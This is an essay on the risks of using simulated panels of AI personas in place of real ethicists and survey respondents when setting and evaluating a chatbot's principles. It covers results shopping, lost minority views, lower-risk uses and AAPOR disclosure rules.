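AI judgments used for training are harder to correct than principles. Outsiders can read published principles and object to them, but nobody is likely to read 100,000 verdicts on which of two answers is better. AI feedback can still be suitable for settled matters, such as whether an answer contains an arithmetic error, because a person can check a few hundred verdicts and estimate how often the model is wrong. But a reviewer who disagrees with the model about whether euthanasia is permissible may have found an error or may hold a different view. The developer would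 need several reviewers with different views to find out whether the judgments favour one side.

If a simulated ethics committee rejects a plan, the developer can run the simulation again. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) use the term "results shopping" for political parties commissioning simulated focus groups until they get the result they want. Suppose a simulated committee approves a doubtful plan in 20 percent of runs. If the runs are independent, a developer who tries ten times has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.8¹⁰). She might not be acting in bad faith, since she could tell herself that each new run fixed a flaw in the prompt.

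Novelli and colleagues also expect organisations that rely on simulations to lose the skills needed to consult people, such as telling polite agreement from real support. They accept that a party which has never done such research might gain from simulations. A company that has never consulted ethicists could make the same argument, but it would have nobody who could tell when the simulation was wrong.

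### From a simulated panel to a chatbot's answer

Suppose a developer wants to decide how her chatbot should discuss capital punishment, and simulates 100 ethicists instead of asking real ones. Suppose also that of 100 real ethicists, 80 think capital punishment is wrong and 20 think it is permissible. Of those 20, 12 believe that some murderers deserve to die, and 8 believe that executions deter murder.

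The simulated panel has 93 opponents of capital punishment and 7 supporters. A minority of 20 would shrink to 7 if the variance fell as much as it did in the worst model Shi and Haupt tested. All seven supporters mention deterrence, and none mentions what murderers deserve. The individual answers could be even worse, since the models in that study were typically off by more than one and a half steps on the five-point scale when asked about capital punishment.

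The developer had decided that the chatbot should treat a position as a serious option if at least 10 percent of ethicists hold it. Support for capital punishment would meet this threshold among real ethicists, but it doesn't among the simulated ones. She therefore writes that the chatbot should say that ethicists overwhelmingly reject capital punishment, and should mention deterrence as the main argument for it.

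During training, a model uses this principle to compare pairs of draft answers, one that treats the question as nearly settled and one that gives the best arguments for both sides. Suppose the model prefers the first kind 60 percent of the time, and the chatbot originally gave both kinds equally often. With β at 0.1, preference training that reached its optimum would make the chatbot treat the question as nearly settled about 98 percent of the time.

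A student asks for the strongest case for capital punishment. The chatbot explains deterrence, says the evidence for it is disputed, and adds that ethicists overwhelmingly disagree. It leaves out the argument most real supporters rely on, which no evidence about murder rates could refute.

To evaluate the chatbot, the developer shows its answers to the same simulated panel, and 93 of the 100 members approve. The panel and the chatbot have the same gap, so this test can't reveal it.

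A real simulation might do less damage. Developers often train chatbots to present both sides of political questions, so the panel might have recommended balance whatever its members' views on capital punishment. People have also debated capital punishment for a long time, and a model asked directly for the arguments in favour would probably include the argument that some criminals deserve to die. The developer's mistake was to count each persona as a separate ethicist.

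She also asked the panel for its views on capital punishment, when she needed to know how a chatbot should discuss it. Someone who thinks capital punishment is wrong may still want a chatbot to explain both sides. Forty randomly chosen ethicists would include, on average, about eight supporters of capital punishment. Those supporters could tell her what the draft had left out, and all forty could say how they think a chatbot should handle the subject.

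### Uses in which a mistake does little harm

Rothschild and colleagues consider simulated responses the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, but they consider using them to test a questionnaire much safer. A researcher has a model fill in the survey many times to find questions that lead to the wrong follow-up or have more than one meaning. For example, personas might answer "Is it wrong for a chatbot to deceive someone?" differently depending on whether they count staying silent as deception. The researcher then rewrites the question, throws the simulated answers away and surveys real ethicists. If the test misses a problem, she is no worse off than without it, as long as she still runs her usual pilot with real people. She needs that pilot because a model will often guess what an unclear question means and answer it without flagging the problem.

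The evidence for using simulations to collect arguments comes from a study in which they measured opinion badly. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Sol, answer policy questions as Korean citizens. The models' answers were off by between 23 and 31 percentage points on average. But when GPT-6 Sol's personas discussed the questions in groups, the number of distinct reasons they gave nearly doubled, and most personas gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues suggest using such discussions to bring out arguments rather than to simulate a public.

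The simulated discussions didn't show which arguments were persuasive. Between 35 and 50 percent of the personas changed sides over three rounds, but in five of the six models, the groups reached nearly the same positions when the personas couldn't see what the others had written. A simulated debate therefore doesn't give a developer good grounds for picking the most convincing argument. She can instead show all the arguments to real ethicists and ask which ones matter and what is missing.

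Simulated experts can also help find gaps in a draft, for a similar reason. If a simulated Kantian points out that a rule against deception doesn't cover cases where a user asks to be fooled, as in a magic trick, the developer can see the gap for herself, whether or not a real Kantian would have raised it. But if the simulated experts find nothing wrong, that is little evidence that the draft is ready to publish, because they may have missed an objection that only a few real experts would make.

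### Two disputed uses

**Predicting a patient's wishes.** Some bioethicists have proposed using computers to predict whether a patient would want a treatment when she can no longer say. The patient is the expert on her own wishes.

Supporters can argue that someone has to decide, and that relatives and doctors are also guessing. The aim is often to do what the patient would have chosen, so a forecast of her choice is the right kind of evidence. A model could also draw on things she wrote or said that her family has forgotten.

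Opponents can reply that a model may predict what most people like the patient would want, rather than what she would want. If 90 percent of similar patients would refuse a treatment, a model that always predicts refusal is right 90 percent of the time but wrong about every patient who would have accepted it. The patient may also have chosen her sister to decide for her because she trusted her, and a more accurate prediction wouldn't give that authority to a hospital's software.

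This use would fail the four questions, but so would a relative's guess, because the patient can't check that either. It therefore matters how the model compares with the alternatives. Researchers could ask patients who can still answer, then see whether the model or the relatives predicted their answers better. If the model did better, a relative might reasonably consult it before deciding. Letting the model decide would need a further argument about who has the right to make the decision.

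**Estimating risks.** In *Scalable Delphi*, language models fill every role on panels that estimate quantities for risk models. Defenders can point out that a question such as how often a type of cyberattack succeeds has a correct answer, which researchers can sometimes find. Researchers can also test a simulated panel on past cases that weren't in its training data, and a rough estimate today may be more useful than a better one in six months. Human experts can also be wrong about rare events, and they rarely get feedback on them either.

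The case against using simulated experts to estimate the risk of rare accidents is that a few dissenters may have the important information. Suppose 90 of 100 experts put the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000, and the other 10 put it at 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 900. If a simulation leaves out the 10, the estimate falls to 1 in 10,000, and the panel's agreement makes it look more certain than it is. Good results on common events wouldn't rule out this error. Rothschild and colleagues warn against assuming that a model that performs well at one task will perform well at another.

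Using a simulated panel to choose which risks human experts should examine first is easier to defend, as long as the experts also examine some of the risks ranked low. Using one to set the level of risk at which a company may release a product is much harder to defend, because an accident might be the first real test of whether that level was right.

### Conditions proposed for political parties

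*Fake Plastic Voters* contains a detailed set of conditions, though it was written for parties that want to simulate focus groups. Novelli and colleagues start from the purpose. If a party wants to learn how voters form and justify their views by talking to one another, it needs a group of real people, however low the stakes. If it wants to compare options, such as three slogans, it may use a simulation under conditions that depend on the risk:

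| Risk | Example | What the party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal exploration | Making a shortlist of slogans | Prompted personas, or personas based on data about voters |
| Decisions that are limited and fairly easy to reverse | Scheduling, allocating staff | Personas based on data, or personas that researchers have also corrected using real people's answers |
| Decisions that are costly to get wrong | Paid advertising, targeting voters | At least the corrected personas, plus tests on real people before anything goes out |

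Under these rules, a party may use a simulation to decide what to test, but never what it finally endorses. It must keep simulated results separate from real ones in internal reports and never present simulated results to the public as real opinion. Novelli and colleagues recommend that one team commission a simulation and another interpret it, which would make it harder to shop for favorable results. They rule out some uses, such as designing messages to keep particular groups from voting, however accurate the simulation is.

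For simulated experts, the conditions lead to much the same conclusions as the four questions. Finding out how ethicists justify their views would require real ethicists. A chatbot's principles would count as high-risk, because an error reaches every user.

The conditions have a weakness: they rank simulations by the kind of data behind them instead of by measured accuracy. Jang and colleagues built personas from the records of 498 people surveyed for a Korean deliberative poll on nuclear reactors, but the personas failed to reproduce the participants' initial opinions. A developer should therefore ask how accurate a simulation has been on similar questions, as well as what data went into it. The conditions are also untested, since the election campaign that Novelli and colleagues use to illustrate them is hypothetical.

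### What professional standards require

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which the pollsters' association AAPOR amended in June, states that AI-generated answers don't come from research participants. Under the code, researchers must identify any such answers in a study and shouldn't call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". They must also disclose how they generated the answers, how many humans responded, and at which steps people checked the AI's work.

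The code covers research on the attitudes of any individuals or groups, so a member who simulated 100 ethicists couldn't call the result a survey of ethicists. Heartland Forward published its "poll" three months before the amendment, but its title and its use of the word "respondents" wouldn't meet the new standard. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* also recommends reporting the sample size for each demographic group and how accurately the simulation places personas in those groups, since misplaced personas can produce group opinions that look plausible but are wrong. For experts, the equivalent would be how accurately the simulation places personas in each specialty.

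These rules apply only to AAPOR's members, and companies that build chatbots don't have to join. Disclosure also works only if people read it. In August 2026, an organisation admitted that it had made up polls as a "social experiment", and AAPOR (2026) reported that at least one news outlet, some poll aggregators and a political candidate had shared them. Those polls were fabricated rather than simulated, but a reporter who doesn't check a poll's method wouldn't notice either kind.

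The code also doesn't set a minimum accuracy or specify which decisions a simulation may inform. A developer could label a simulated panel correctly, disclose every prompt, and still train a chatbot on the panel's errors. The rules may change soon, because AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) replaces the code's fixed five-year reviews with more frequent ones to keep up with AI.
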